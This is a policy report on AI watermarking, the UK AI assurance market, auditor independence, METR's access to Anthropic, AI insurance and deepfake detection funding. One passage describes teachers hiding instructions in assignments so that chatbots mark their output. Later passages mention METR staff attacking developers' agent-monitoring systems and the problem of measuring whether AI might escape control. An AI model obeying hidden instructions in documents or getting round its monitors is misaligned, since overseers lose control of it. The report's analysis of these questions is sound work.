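A watermark is of little use to a teacher who has no detector. OpenAI limits its text detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because of the risk of errors. Anthropic's is in a private preview for groups such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and educational organisations. There are good reasons for this caution, since a student with unlimited access could keep editing an essay until the mark disappeared, much as fraudsters practise on voice detectors. But restricting access also protects developers from the loss of customers that OpenAI feared, because users have less reason to leave if hardly anyone can check their work.

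Each developer also has its own key, so Claude's detector can't recognise ChatGPT's watermark, and a school would have to check an essay with several detectors. If it used five, each with a 1% false positive rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 5% of the essays that students wrote themselves. A shared checking service could set a stricter threshold for each detector and return a single result. Images already have a common standard, C2PA, which attaches a signed record of a file's origin, but text loses such a record when somebody copies and pastes it.

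Neither a law nor a shared standard ensures that every model's text is watermarked. Most text watermarking happens while the model is choosing words, so someone running a downloaded model on their own computer can skip that step. Brookings, another Washington think tank, concludes that watermarks can realistically identify most content from popular models but will be of limited use when the stakes are high. Watermarks could still help schools, because many students will use whichever chatbot is most convenient.

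In their 2025 position paper *LLM Watermarking Should Align Stakeholders' Incentives for Practical Adoption*, Yuheng Bu and others argue that watermarks have spread slowly because developers bear the competitive risk while other people get most of the benefit. One way around this, they suggest, is to let the person who wants detection add the watermark. A teacher hides an instruction in an assignment, for example to favour certain words. A student who pastes the whole assignment into a chatbot gets an answer with that pattern, which the teacher can look for. The developer doesn't have to mark anyone else's text, so it has less reason to fear losing customers.

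The method fails if the student retypes the question or notices the instruction. It also conflicts with other safety work. Developers and monitoring companies are trying to stop AI systems from obeying instructions hidden in documents, and a chatbot that ignores instructions hidden by a thief might also ignore those hidden by a teacher.

Schools and regulators also need to know which detectors work. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2 December 2026) reports that the French developer's detector catches 91% to 95% of watermarked text at a false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's figures are for a false positive rate of 1%. Each company also chose its own test texts, so these figures don't show which detector is better. Public money could pay for an independent comparison if the developers gave the testers access.

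## Independent audits and Britain's AI assurance market

Comparing detectors is one of many jobs an independent auditor could do. The British government calls this kind of work AI assurance, meaning tools and services that measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy an AI system is, and has tried to measure how much of it companies already sell. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), the first study of the market by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was published in November 2024. It estimated that 524 companies supplied assurance in the UK, employing about 12,600 people and producing £1.01 billion of gross value added, which is the value of their output minus what they bought from other firms to produce it. In September 2025, the government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) projected that this figure would exceed £18.8 billion by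 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to adopting AI.

### What the £1 billion covers

Independent audits are only a small part of this market. DSIT also counts advice, training and procedures that help companies manage the risks of AI, and technical tools for assessing AI systems. The market therefore includes consultants who show banks how to fill in risk assessments and companies that sell software for measuring bias. DSIT leaves out non-profit organisations and universities because they don't sell commercial services, although some of them do very demanding tests of advanced models.

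The consultancy Frontier Economics, which produced the estimate, found 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms, 84 specialists and 33 companies that adopt AI and do assurance in-house. The specialists, most of them small, contributed £360 million. The other 440 companies mainly do other things, so the total depends on how much of their work counts as assurance. The share of suppliers in London is also uncertain, at between 47% and 69%.

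None of these groups corresponds exactly to independent auditors. A specialist might sell tools that customers run on their own systems, while a large diversified firm might audit other companies. The roadmap says only that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market. Developers are the largest group of suppliers, and DSIT suggests this is because they already know how they built and tested their models, information that an outsider has to request.

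The roadmap also cites DSIT's 2024 study for a count of 161 UK-based assurance firms, but the study's headline figure is 524. The roadmap doesn't explain the difference. The 161 probably covers only companies headquartered in Britain, while the 524 includes foreign companies that sell there. DSIT describes all 84 specialists as UK-based, so they would then be about half of the 161.

DSIT's study projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing about as fast as it had over the previous five years, even with many barriers still in place. That would take growth of about 18% a year, while reaching £18.8 billion by then would take about 30% a year for 11 years. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) give 2030 as the date for the larger figure, apparently by mistake. Meeting that date would require growth of more than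 60% a year.

DSIT also estimated that customers might be willing to spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more. This is an estimate of possible sales, and doesn't show that the extra assurance would be worth its cost. DSIT provided better evidence of a shortage when it found that most buyers want assurance to protect their reputations, and may overlook risks that wouldn't embarrass them. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

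### Four barriers

The roadmap names four barriers to a better market: unclear quality, scarce skills, poor access to information and too little joint research.

Buyers can't easily tell good assurance from bad. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but none come from an organisation that UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body, has approved. The technical standards that auditors would check against are also unfinished. The result could be a market for lemons, in which low-quality providers drive out better ones because buyers can't tell them apart.

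The roadmap adds that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. The figure comes from the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit, and represents seven of the 18 tools it examined. These were mostly guidance and frameworks from governments and international bodies, not products that British companies sell. According to DSIT's earlier study, the forum counted tools that "mention, recommend, or incorporate" a problematic measure, so a document could count without requiring anyone to use one.

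One of the measures the forum criticised was the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from American employment law that regulators devised as a first check on hiring. Under this rule, a hiring process looks suspect if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The forum objected to tools that applied the rule to AI in other settings. A lender that approved 50% of men and 41% of women would pass, because 41% is 82% of 50%, even if the women were just as likely to repay. The forum's finding is a good reason to distrust some official advice, but it doesn't show how many commercial tools are harmful.

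Skilled auditors are scarce partly because they may need to understand machine learning, the law and the client's industry. Research for the government by the Alan Turing Institute found that assurance firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and often impractical. A firm that trains an auditor may lose them to a rival, so firms have a reason to train too few. Still, some shortage is normal in a young industry, and higher pay may reduce it without public money.

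Access to information is harder to buy. Some audits need only a company's documents, while others need "white box" access to a model's inner workings. Clients may refuse access because they fear for their trade secrets, don't want to delay a product or don't realise that their system is risky. Secure enclaves can help a little, though the developer still has to agree to the test. These are closed computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model while both sides keep their secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried them out.

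The usual case for public funding applies best to joint research, because firms can copy an audit method that another firm paid to develop. The roadmap says that market incentives to invest in such methods are weak and that Britain has few places where developers and auditors can work on them together. The government has funded a little of this work before. Its Fairness Innovation Challenge gave more than £500,000 to four teams working on ways to find and reduce bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education, and anyone can now use what they produced.

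### When the client chooses the auditor

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Suppose a client pays an auditor £50,000 a year and could keep them on for five years. If a critical report carries a 40% chance of losing the client, it costs the auditor £100,000 on average. If a false report has a 5% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost the auditor £1 million, the average cost is only £50,000, so the auditor is financially better off lying.

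Two changes could reverse this. Someone other than the client could appoint the auditor, so that the auditor wouldn't lose any business by writing a critical report. Or inspectors could recheck one report in five, which would raise the expected penalty to about £200,000 if the rechecks always exposed false reports.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested both changes together in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The researchers studied 473 of these factories over two years. For about half of the factories, chosen at random, the researchers assigned the auditor and paid a fixed fee from a common pool. They also sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

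Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, when 59% actually did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. Pollution then fell, and the dirtiest factories cut theirs the most. Some auditing firms worked under both systems and gave more honest reports under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the false readings. But the researchers made several changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one mattered.

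In the Gujarat trial, a second engineer could test the same chimney to check the first one's report. Some AI audits allow a similar check. For example, two auditors who use the same data to test whether a recruitment tool favours men should get about the same answer. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Developers also don't make standard claims about this risk that an outsider could confirm or refute. Two careful auditors might honestly disagree, so a second audit wouldn't necessarily expose a lenient one. Taking the choice of auditor away from the developer would still help, but probably less than the Gujarat trial suggests.

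### METR's money and access

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, deals with the conflict of interest by not charging the companies it assesses. It runs on donations, and developers supply access to their models and free credits for using them. It doesn't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies. METR's *Updates* record that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Its donors are paying for something close to a public good, since anyone can read the reports METR publishes.

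METR can't use that money to buy access to a developer's secrets. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it study their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. Other assessments had tighter terms. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) had ten business days to run its own tests and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR signed off on the final text. For a review published in October, Anthropic could veto publication. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say that the company removed nothing and that they didn't change their conclusions.

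Anthropic then promised METR "employee-like access". Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to study the private information and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

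In its largest assessment of Anthropic so far, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or about half a person-year in total.

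METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was very unsure of the figure and wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on this index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

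Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table describing the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

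Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how a company doubled its pace would interest every rival. But keeping the evidence hidden means outsiders have to trust METR's judgment, and METR itself says that much of this evidence was consistent with several answers. A regulator with a legal right to see the evidence and a duty to keep it secret could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

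METR has criticised Anthropic in public despite relying on it for access. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's report on the risks of automating AI research didn't adequately support its own conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and badly framed survey of staff. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR's staff have also found new weaknesses in the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own agents. One staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system, and another later did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems.

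Others think that METR is too close to the companies it assesses. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks real independence and has only the powers Anthropic chooses to give it. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify some of these people.

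The most serious of these objections is probably that developers can withdraw access. Just as an auditor in Gujarat could lose a fee, METR could lose the access it needs for its work, so it too has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A law giving approved evaluators a right of access would change that, but more donations wouldn't. Developers do have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they didn't reach anything sensitive.

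### Paying for audits and creating demand for them

The British government's AI Assurance Innovation Fund is due to spend £11 million on new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. It targets work that private investors have little reason to support, so much of what it pays for may not happen otherwise. But the sum is small, at about 1% of the assurance market's annual value added and roughly a fifth of what METR raised in six months. Progress also seems slow. The government planned to open the first round in spring 2026, but in late July the OECD policy tracker's entry, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), still described the £11 million as money that the fund "will issue" and listed no awards.

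The government has moved further on professional certification. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) describes the launch in June of an AI Assurance Consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing. techUK is a trade association and is taking part in the consortium. In its first year, the consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills each job requires and list the information auditors need from clients. A certificate for individuals could follow, probably starting with AI auditors.

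The government also considered certifying the methods that auditors use and accrediting whole firms, but decided that the market was too young for either. According to its roadmap, certification under the Common Criteria, the scheme that Anderson criticised for letting vendors choose their examiner, typically took between six months and a year and cost more than many firms would pay. Certifying individuals is cheaper and would help buyers recognise competent auditors, but it would do less to change auditors' motives. Auditors in Gujarat filed false readings even though they already needed official approval.

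Government purchases could do more to reduce the conflict of interest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the AI Security Institute help set requirements for assurance firms, that UKAS certify the firms that meet them, and that public bodies then hire from among those firms. If a hospital trust wants to buy a diagnostic system, the trust, rather than the developer, can choose and pay the auditor, and it has good reason to want an honest audit. This works only for AI that public bodies buy, although the same certificate might help the firms win private customers.

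Mandatory audits reach more companies, and some British ones already buy assurance with foreign laws in mind. One such law, in New York City, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Researchers checked 391 employers in the city and found only 18 published audits. The law gives employers wide discretion over whether their tools are covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. In Gujarat, factories got their audits, but the results were often false. A mandate therefore needs a clear scope and a regulator willing to enforce it. Developers could still pay for the audits through a common fund that the regulator uses to hire the auditors.

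Making developers liable for the harm they cause wouldn't lead them to buy every worthwhile audit, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. Consider a developer worth £10 billion whose system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of doing £500 billion of damage. The expected damage is £500 million a year, but the developer expects to lose only £10 million. If audits costing £20 million a year halved the risk, they would save society £250 million a year but the developer only £5 million, so the developer wouldn't buy them even under perfect liability law.

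Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap. If the developer had to carry £50 billion of cover, the same audits would cut the insurer's expected payout by £25 million a year, so the insurer would gain by insisting on them. The insurer could also charge careless developers more or refuse to cover them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* weighs these benefits against moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because somebody else will pay. It finds that the case for insurance is strongest for catastrophes that mostly hurt outsiders, since customers already punish a company whose ordinary products fail.

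The article therefore recommends a narrow mandate. A few leading developers would have to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude, preferably through a mutual, which is an insurer that its customers own. They couldn't use a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, because the risk would then stay with the developer. Cristian Trout, who wrote the article, works for a company that insures AI, though the company didn't fund the research.

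A mutual could also pay for research that no developer would fund alone. If a £30 million project would reduce the expected insured losses of each of five developers by £10 million, none of them would pay for it. A mutual that covered all five would save £50 million, so it could fund the project out of premiums and share the results with its members. This would deal with the spillover between developers without taxpayers' money, but not with harm above the limit of the cover, which neither the insurer nor the developer would take into account.

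Insurers have a mixed record as private regulators. They have audited clients and paid for safety research, but critics say they have also charged too little to win customers and accepted box-ticking in place of real care. A single mutual insurer would have no rivals to undercut, but it would still find it very hard to set a fair premium for a disaster that has never happened. Its members might also agree to go easy on themselves, since they would own the organisation that ordered their audits. But each member would have to help pay for the others' disasters, which is a good reason to want the others strictly audited. American nuclear operators are in a similar position, because the law makes all of them contribute if an accident at one reactor costs more than its insurance covers.

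## Deepfake detection before and after public research money

Auditors usually have an AI developer's permission, and often its data, but someone checking a suspicious video has only the video, and if it is fake, its maker was trying to fool them. The US government began funding research on this problem in 2016, a year before the word "deepfake" appeared. Dozens of companies now sell detectors, though it is easier to trace the public funding than to show what it changed.

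### What DARPA paid for

The money came from DARPA, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the American military. According to DARPA's *RDT&E Project Justification* (2017), experts could already expose many doctored photographs in 2016, but slowly and by hand. DARPA's Media Forensics programme (MediFor) set out to automate this work for military and intelligence analysts. A second programme, Semantic Forensics (SemaFor), ran from 2020 to September 2024.

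The table shows the funding received or requested for each programme. The figures up to 2018 come from DARPA's budget documents. The later ones come from the Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2020), a briefing for members of Congress, and its 2021 and 2023 updates.

| US financial year | MediFor | SemaFor |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $17.0 million | – |
| 2017 | $19.1 million | – |
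| 2018 | $28.9 million (planned) | – |
| 2019 | $17.5 million | – |
| 2020 | $5.3 million | $9.7 million |
| 2021 | – | $19.7 million |
| 2022 | – | $23.4 million (requested) |
| 2023 | – | $22 million |
| 2024 | – | $18 million (requested) |

The two DARPA programmes cost about $180 million over nine years, if the agency received the funding it planned and requested. Palo Alto Networks paid three and a half times as much to buy Protect AI.

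MediFor's researchers looked for several kinds of inconsistency, including mismatched noise in the pixels. A camera's sensor has tiny flaws that leave a faint pattern of noise in every photograph it takes, so a face pasted in from another photograph has the wrong pattern. Software can detect this even when a person can't see it. Other checks tested whether the scene was physically plausible. If two men standing side by side on a sunny day cast shadows in opposite directions, at least one of them probably came from another picture. An algorithm could also compare a picture with outside information, such as weather records showing that it rained throughout a supposedly sunny rally.

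A skilled forger may beat any one of these checks, so MediFor combined them. Each algorithm gave an image or video an integrity score, and another algorithm merged the scores into one. An analyst with 10,000 videos could then start with the least trustworthy. GovCIO Media & Research's *DARPA Launches New Programs to Detect Falsified Media* also describes models of how prominent people, such as the President, move their heads and faces. Software could compare the movements in a suspicious video with how the real person usually moves.

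Social networks compress uploaded videos, which can destroy pixel traces such as the sensor pattern. By 2018, DARPA was asking for methods that worked on compressed files and on images generated entirely by AI.

DARPA's SemaFor program focused more on meaning. *SemaFor* explains that a forger can often fool a statistical detector with a little more data or computing power, but that the image generators of the time also made mistakes of sense, such as giving a woman two different earrings. DARPA hoped this would favour the defender, because a single wrong detail can expose a forgery. Generators have since become much better at such details, so that advantage has probably shrunk.

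DARPA chose teams led by the software company Kitware, the research institute SRI International, Purdue University and the University of California, Berkeley, to work on detection, attribution and characterisation (DARPA, 2021). If a news story with a photograph appears under a well-known newspaper's name, a detection algorithm checks whether AI made or altered the photograph. An attribution algorithm checks whether the story came from that newspaper, for example by comparing its style with the newspaper's usual writing. A characterisation algorithm is meant to assess whether the forger intended harm, which is especially hard because the same picture can be used in a joke or a smear.

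### Handing the work over

In March 2024 DARPA announced that the technology was ready for others to use. By then the two programmes had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods", according to DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (2024). The agency opened a catalogue of free, open-source tools and started AI FORCE, a series of small competitions to build models that recognise AI-generated images.

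A year later, DARPA handed the AI FORCE competition to the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the American non-profit UL Research Institutes. Under the agreement, described in DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025), the institute would also award research grants at academic conferences, so outside researchers would have a reason to keep working on the problem after SemaFor's budget ran out.

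DARPA also gave a commercialisation contract to Aptima, which had led SemaFor's testing. Biometric Update's *DARPA taps Aptima to bring media forensics to market amid deepfake surge* reports that Aptima's job is to identify markets, build prototypes that work outside military settings and find ways to reach customers. The contract suggests that releasing the code wasn't enough. A newsroom can't do much with research software that has no support staff, no simple interface and nobody to update it.

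There is little public evidence that anyone uses the results. In December 2024 DARPA was working with a major news outlet and a company with Hollywood clients, but they were still discussing possible uses in workshops, according to DARPA's *I2O Office Wide Proposers Day Presentation* (2024). The following March, DARPA said it had been moving tools into government, but it didn't name the agencies or say how many people used the tools. Intelligence agencies were among MediFor's intended users, and they would have good reason not to disclose that they use the tools.

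Knowledge can also reach the market through people. Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor, helped develop the models of how world leaders move, partly with DARPA's money. He later co-founded GetReal, which sells deepfake detection to businesses. Farid was a leading expert on faked photographs long before MediFor, so he might have started the company anyway. Still, counting open-source downloads would not measure this kind of benefit.

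DARPA probably paid for research that companies wouldn't have funded in 2016, when few customers had encountered a deepfake. Judging whether that research was worth $180 million is much harder without knowing who uses it.

### The companies selling detectors

The best count of the market comes from DSIT's *Deepfake detection technology*, a study that the British government commissioned from the consultancy PUBLIC and published in March 2026. It identified 59 outside suppliers of deepfake detection worldwide as of 2025. CoinGeek's *Early stage deepfake detection market on rise* reports that 23 were headquartered in the United States and seven in the UK. The number of suppliers had risen by nearly 380% since 2017, which implies there were about a dozen that year.

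According to Biometric Update's *UK deepfake detection report forecasts continued growth for sector*, 83% of these companies are micro or small enterprises. Many are still at the pre-seed or seed stage, the earliest rounds of investment, when a company may not have a finished product. Yet the average company had raised £25 million.

A few large firms could easily produce that £25 million average. If it covers all 59 companies, they raised about £1.5 billion between them. Suppose the 49 smallest raised £2 million each, or £98 million in total. The other ten would then have raised nearly £138 million each, and a typical company would have raised far less than the average. Some rounds in 2025 were small. Biometric Update's *Industrialized deception of deepfakes makes 2025 tipping point for detection market* reports that the Italian fraud-prevention firm Trustfull raised €6 million and the London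 biometrics firm Keyless raised €1.9 million.

At the exchange rate CoinGeek used, £1.5 billion is about $2 billion, or eleven times what DARPA spent. Some of it probably paid for other products, because not all of the firms specialise in deepfakes. But private investors clearly put money into deepfake detection too.

DARPA's research may have encouraged some of this investment by showing which methods worked. The timing fits, but the sharp increase in deepfakes is a simpler explanation that fits too. The British government's *Science-led collaboration against deepfakes* puts the number shared in 2025 at around eight million, up from half a million two years earlier. The higher figure is uncertain, because an earlier case study, *Innovating to detect deepfakes and protect the public*, gave it as a projection. Even a much smaller rise would have attracted new companies. A researcher could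 test the two explanations by checking how many of the 59 use methods from MediFor or SemaFor, or employ people who worked on those programs.

The research firm Goode Intelligence, cited by Biometric Update, predicts that revenue from voice and face checks will keep growing, from more than $3 billion in 2026 to $6.1 billion in 2028. It expects the number of checks to rise from about 6 billion to 12.2 billion, or about 50 cents a check in both years. That much revenue seems odd for a market made up mainly of tiny firms, but much of it would presumably go to large identity-checking companies that include deepfake detection in a broader service.

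### Who buys and who goes without

Banks and identity checkers have the clearest reason to buy deepfake detection, since they lose money when a fake customer gets through. Biometric Update's managing editor, Chris Burt, says that organisations now choose it together with tools that check documents or confirm that a live person is in front of the camera. This gives companies that sell the whole package an advantage over small specialists.

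These products don't suit a newsroom very well, even if it can afford them. A bank controls much of the check, since it can ask a customer to turn their head and may already have their photograph. A journalist might receive a blurred clip of a stranger after it has been copied and compressed many times. Newsrooms also tend to have less to spend than banks, as in the earlier example where a single price shut them out.

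When nobody can tell whether a video is real, much of the harm falls on people who wouldn't buy a detector. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo appeared in a video meant to show that he was healthy. His opponents called it a deepfake and later cited it as part of their justification for an attempted coup. Outside experts couldn't establish whether the video was authentic. A reliable detector might have been very valuable to people in Gabon, but few of them would have bought one.

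Courts need skilled people as well as detection software. PA Consulting's *Deepfakes A Human Challenge*, a response to a British government challenge in 2024, recommends giving courts the roles and skills to test digital evidence. A score of 85% from a secret algorithm doesn't help a judge much unless somebody can explain how often the algorithm is wrong on similar recordings. A defendant with little money may also be unable to afford an expert to question the score.

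British police officers told a government team that one seized phone can hold up to a million images of child abuse. Officers need to know which images show real children who may still be in danger. A detector could help them decide where to look first, but a mistake could lead an officer to set aside a picture of a real child.

A woman who finds her face in a pornographic deepfake already knows it is fake, so her main difficulty may be getting the website to take it down. In February 2026 Britain made it illegal to create or request intimate deepfakes of adults without their consent. According to *Government leads global fight against deepfake threats* (2026), ministers were also making the creation of non-consensual intimate images a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, so that platforms can be required to act before anyone complains. A platform with that duty has to pay for its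 own detection, which helps victims more than a subsidised detector they would have to run themselves.

The Online Safety Act could create more demand in other areas too. But according to Biometric Update, the safety industry finds the law's application to deepfakes unclear, and platforms are waiting to see what happens. Clearer rules might therefore increase sales without a grant.

### Free tools for journalists

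TrueMedia.org used charitable money to try to fill the gap for newsrooms. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, founded it to help people identify deepfakes during the 2024 elections. Uber co-founder Garrett Camp funded it through his foundation. About 15 people, including volunteers and interns, ran the service, which combined six of their own detection models with tools from other organisations. It opened to journalists in April 2024 and to everyone in September.

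The service shut in January 2025. GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open source its AI deepfake detector* reports that its high running cost was one reason. The team considered raising more money or becoming a business, but decided this didn't fit its charter. Etzioni had always seen it as a project for 2024. He said the expected flood of election disinformation hadn't arrived, though he still thought society was unprepared for a large attack.

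TrueMedia.org's users had submitted more than 60,000 images, videos and sound clips by then, according to its closing notice, *We're shutting down our deepfake detector and open-sourcing our technology* (2025). That is roughly 220 a day. A service for journalists needs many of the same models and engineers as one for banks, but must spread the cost over far fewer checks.

TrueMedia.org's *Open source release* (2025) made the detectors and the website's software available under a licence that allows commercial use. Georgetown University took over development later that year, according to the McCourt School of Public Policy's *TrueMedia finds new home at Georgetown's McCourt School*. GeekWire reported that Georgetown planned to bring the service back online before the end of 2025, with a former TrueMedia.org product manager helping to lead the work. The free code made this possible, but running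 the service still required staff and computers.

University researchers run another free service. Siwei Lyu, an expert on fake media at the University at Buffalo, received so many requests from journalists and others that his laboratory built a website, *DeepFake O'Meter*, to handle them. According to the site, it runs several published detection algorithms on a file. Journalists can easily see whether the algorithms agree, but agreement may be falsely reassuring if the algorithms were all trained on similar fakes.

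The European Union has funded tools for journalists since 2016. Its InVID project produced a free browser plug-in for checking videos, and later EU projects called WeVerify and vera.ai extended it. The French news agency AFP helps to develop it. The plug-in splits a video into still frames that a journalist can look up in image search engines. These searches often show that the video is several years old or comes from another country. A deepfake detector would not flag such footage, because it is genuine.

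Later versions added tools for recognising AI-generated material, though some advanced features are open only to journalists, fact-checkers and researchers who register. The EU has funded the work through projects lasting about three years each. Short projects are an awkward way to fund a tool that needs constant upkeep, but successive grants have kept this one in use for most of a decade. AFP's involvement probably helped, because its own reporters need the plug-in to work.

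### Accuracy outside the laboratory

TrueMedia.org also left behind one of the best tests of detectors. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025), Nuria Alina Chandra, Etzioni and colleagues collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The material had circulated in 2024, covered 52 languages, and came from social media and users of the detection service.

Researchers' free detectors did much worse on this material than on older test sets. Chandra and colleagues found that scores on a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake fell by 45% for images, 48% for sound and 50% for video. Commercial detectors did better. The best judged about 78% of videos, 82% of images and 89% of sound clips correctly, but none matched the estimated accuracy of forensic experts.

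At 78% accuracy, a detector that errs equally often on real and fake videos will flag 22 of every 100 genuine ones as fake. A politician filmed taking a bribe could then cite that result as evidence that the recording was fake. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney call the advantage that liars gain from deepfakes the "liar's dividend", and an unreliable detector can increase it.

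The test was probably harder than a bank's daily work, because people tend to submit files that already look suspicious. This makes it a better guide for newsrooms. In other 2025 research with similar results, Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, and South Korea's Sungkyunkwan University found that none of 16 leading detectors could reliably identify real-world deepfakes. According to *Deepfake Detection in the UK* (2026), a summary by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies, the British market study also found that accuracy often drops significantly outside controlled tests, just as voice detectors struggle on real telephone lines.

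### Paying for tools that go out of date

Detectors also become less effective over time. In 2018 Lyu and his colleagues noticed that people in deepfake videos rarely blinked, probably because the photographs used to train the software mostly showed open eyes. They built a detector around this clue, but within weeks of posting a draft of their paper online, they received fake videos in which people blinked normally.

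Some analysts expect deepfake generators and detectors to keep adapting to each other, the Congressional Research Service notes, and would rather see platforms label or authenticate content. If they are right, a detector funded by a single grant won't stay useful for long. MediFor ended in 2021, before today's kinds of image and video generators became widely available, so some of its methods must have quickly become less useful.

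A detector can be worth funding even if it soon becomes outdated. Suppose a £3 million grant pays for one that prevents £2 million of harm in its first year, and new kinds of fake halve its value every year after that. It would prevent about £3.9 million of harm over five years, more than the grant cost. Spending another £500,000 a year from the second year onward to keep it fully up to date would raise the harm prevented to £10 million and the total cost to £5 million. The £2 million spent on upkeep would therefore prevent about £6.1 million of additional harm, a much better return than the original grant's.

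Companies with paying customers can use subscription income to keep their deepfake detectors current. A company that supplies a bank also has to do so or lose the contract. Detectors for newsrooms and courts rarely bring in that income, so a government that pays to build one should expect to keep paying for updates or find another organisation that will.

Some detection research stays useful for longer. A model of how a president moves, for example, relies more on the person's real habits than on the flaws of a particular generator, although it needs plenty of genuine footage and does not help ordinary people. Chandra and colleagues found that open-source detectors improved when retrained on the 2024 material, so a shared, regularly updated collection of real-world fakes could help many developers at once.

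### Britain's shared tests

The British government has put much of its effort into tests of this kind. Its first Deepfake Detection Challenge grew out of a proposal in late 2023 by the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Officials, companies and academics chose five problems, and participants had eight weeks to work on them, using a platform built for the challenge with about two million real and synthetic files. The organisers received 17 entries and picked six teams, including IBM and the University of Southampton, to show their work in July 2024. The Accelerated Capability Environment (ACE), a government unit that connects public bodies with technology companies, describes the event in *Innovative solutions unveiled at the Deepfake Detection Challenge Showcase* (2024).

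Four of the six teams went on to benchmark tests and trials with users. Some of their entries were existing products, which limits how much of the technology we can credit to the challenge. The challenge may still have shown officials which products were worth buying.

The organisers found the two million files less useful than they had hoped. They concluded that participants needed carefully chosen data, and that files closer to real police work would have helped. In a later project on a government detector called EVITA, ACE put less emphasis on volume and built a reusable "gold standard" test set, which also covers detectors for child sexual abuse material. A private company generally can't build such a collection, because possessing the images is a serious crime. This makes the case for public provision unusually strong, since the obstacle is legal and a buyer couldn't pay to remove it.

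Companies can build shared tests for ordinary deepfakes on their own. Facebook ran a public competition in 2019 and 2020 with more than 100,000 videos and $1 million in prizes. The winning model was right about 65% of the time on videos that participants hadn't seen. Facebook had a direct interest in better detectors for its own platform, but less reason to keep the test up to date for everyone else.

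A common test also eases the lemons problem, because buyers can compare detectors on the same files. The British market study identified inconsistent accuracy measures and test data as a barrier to growth.

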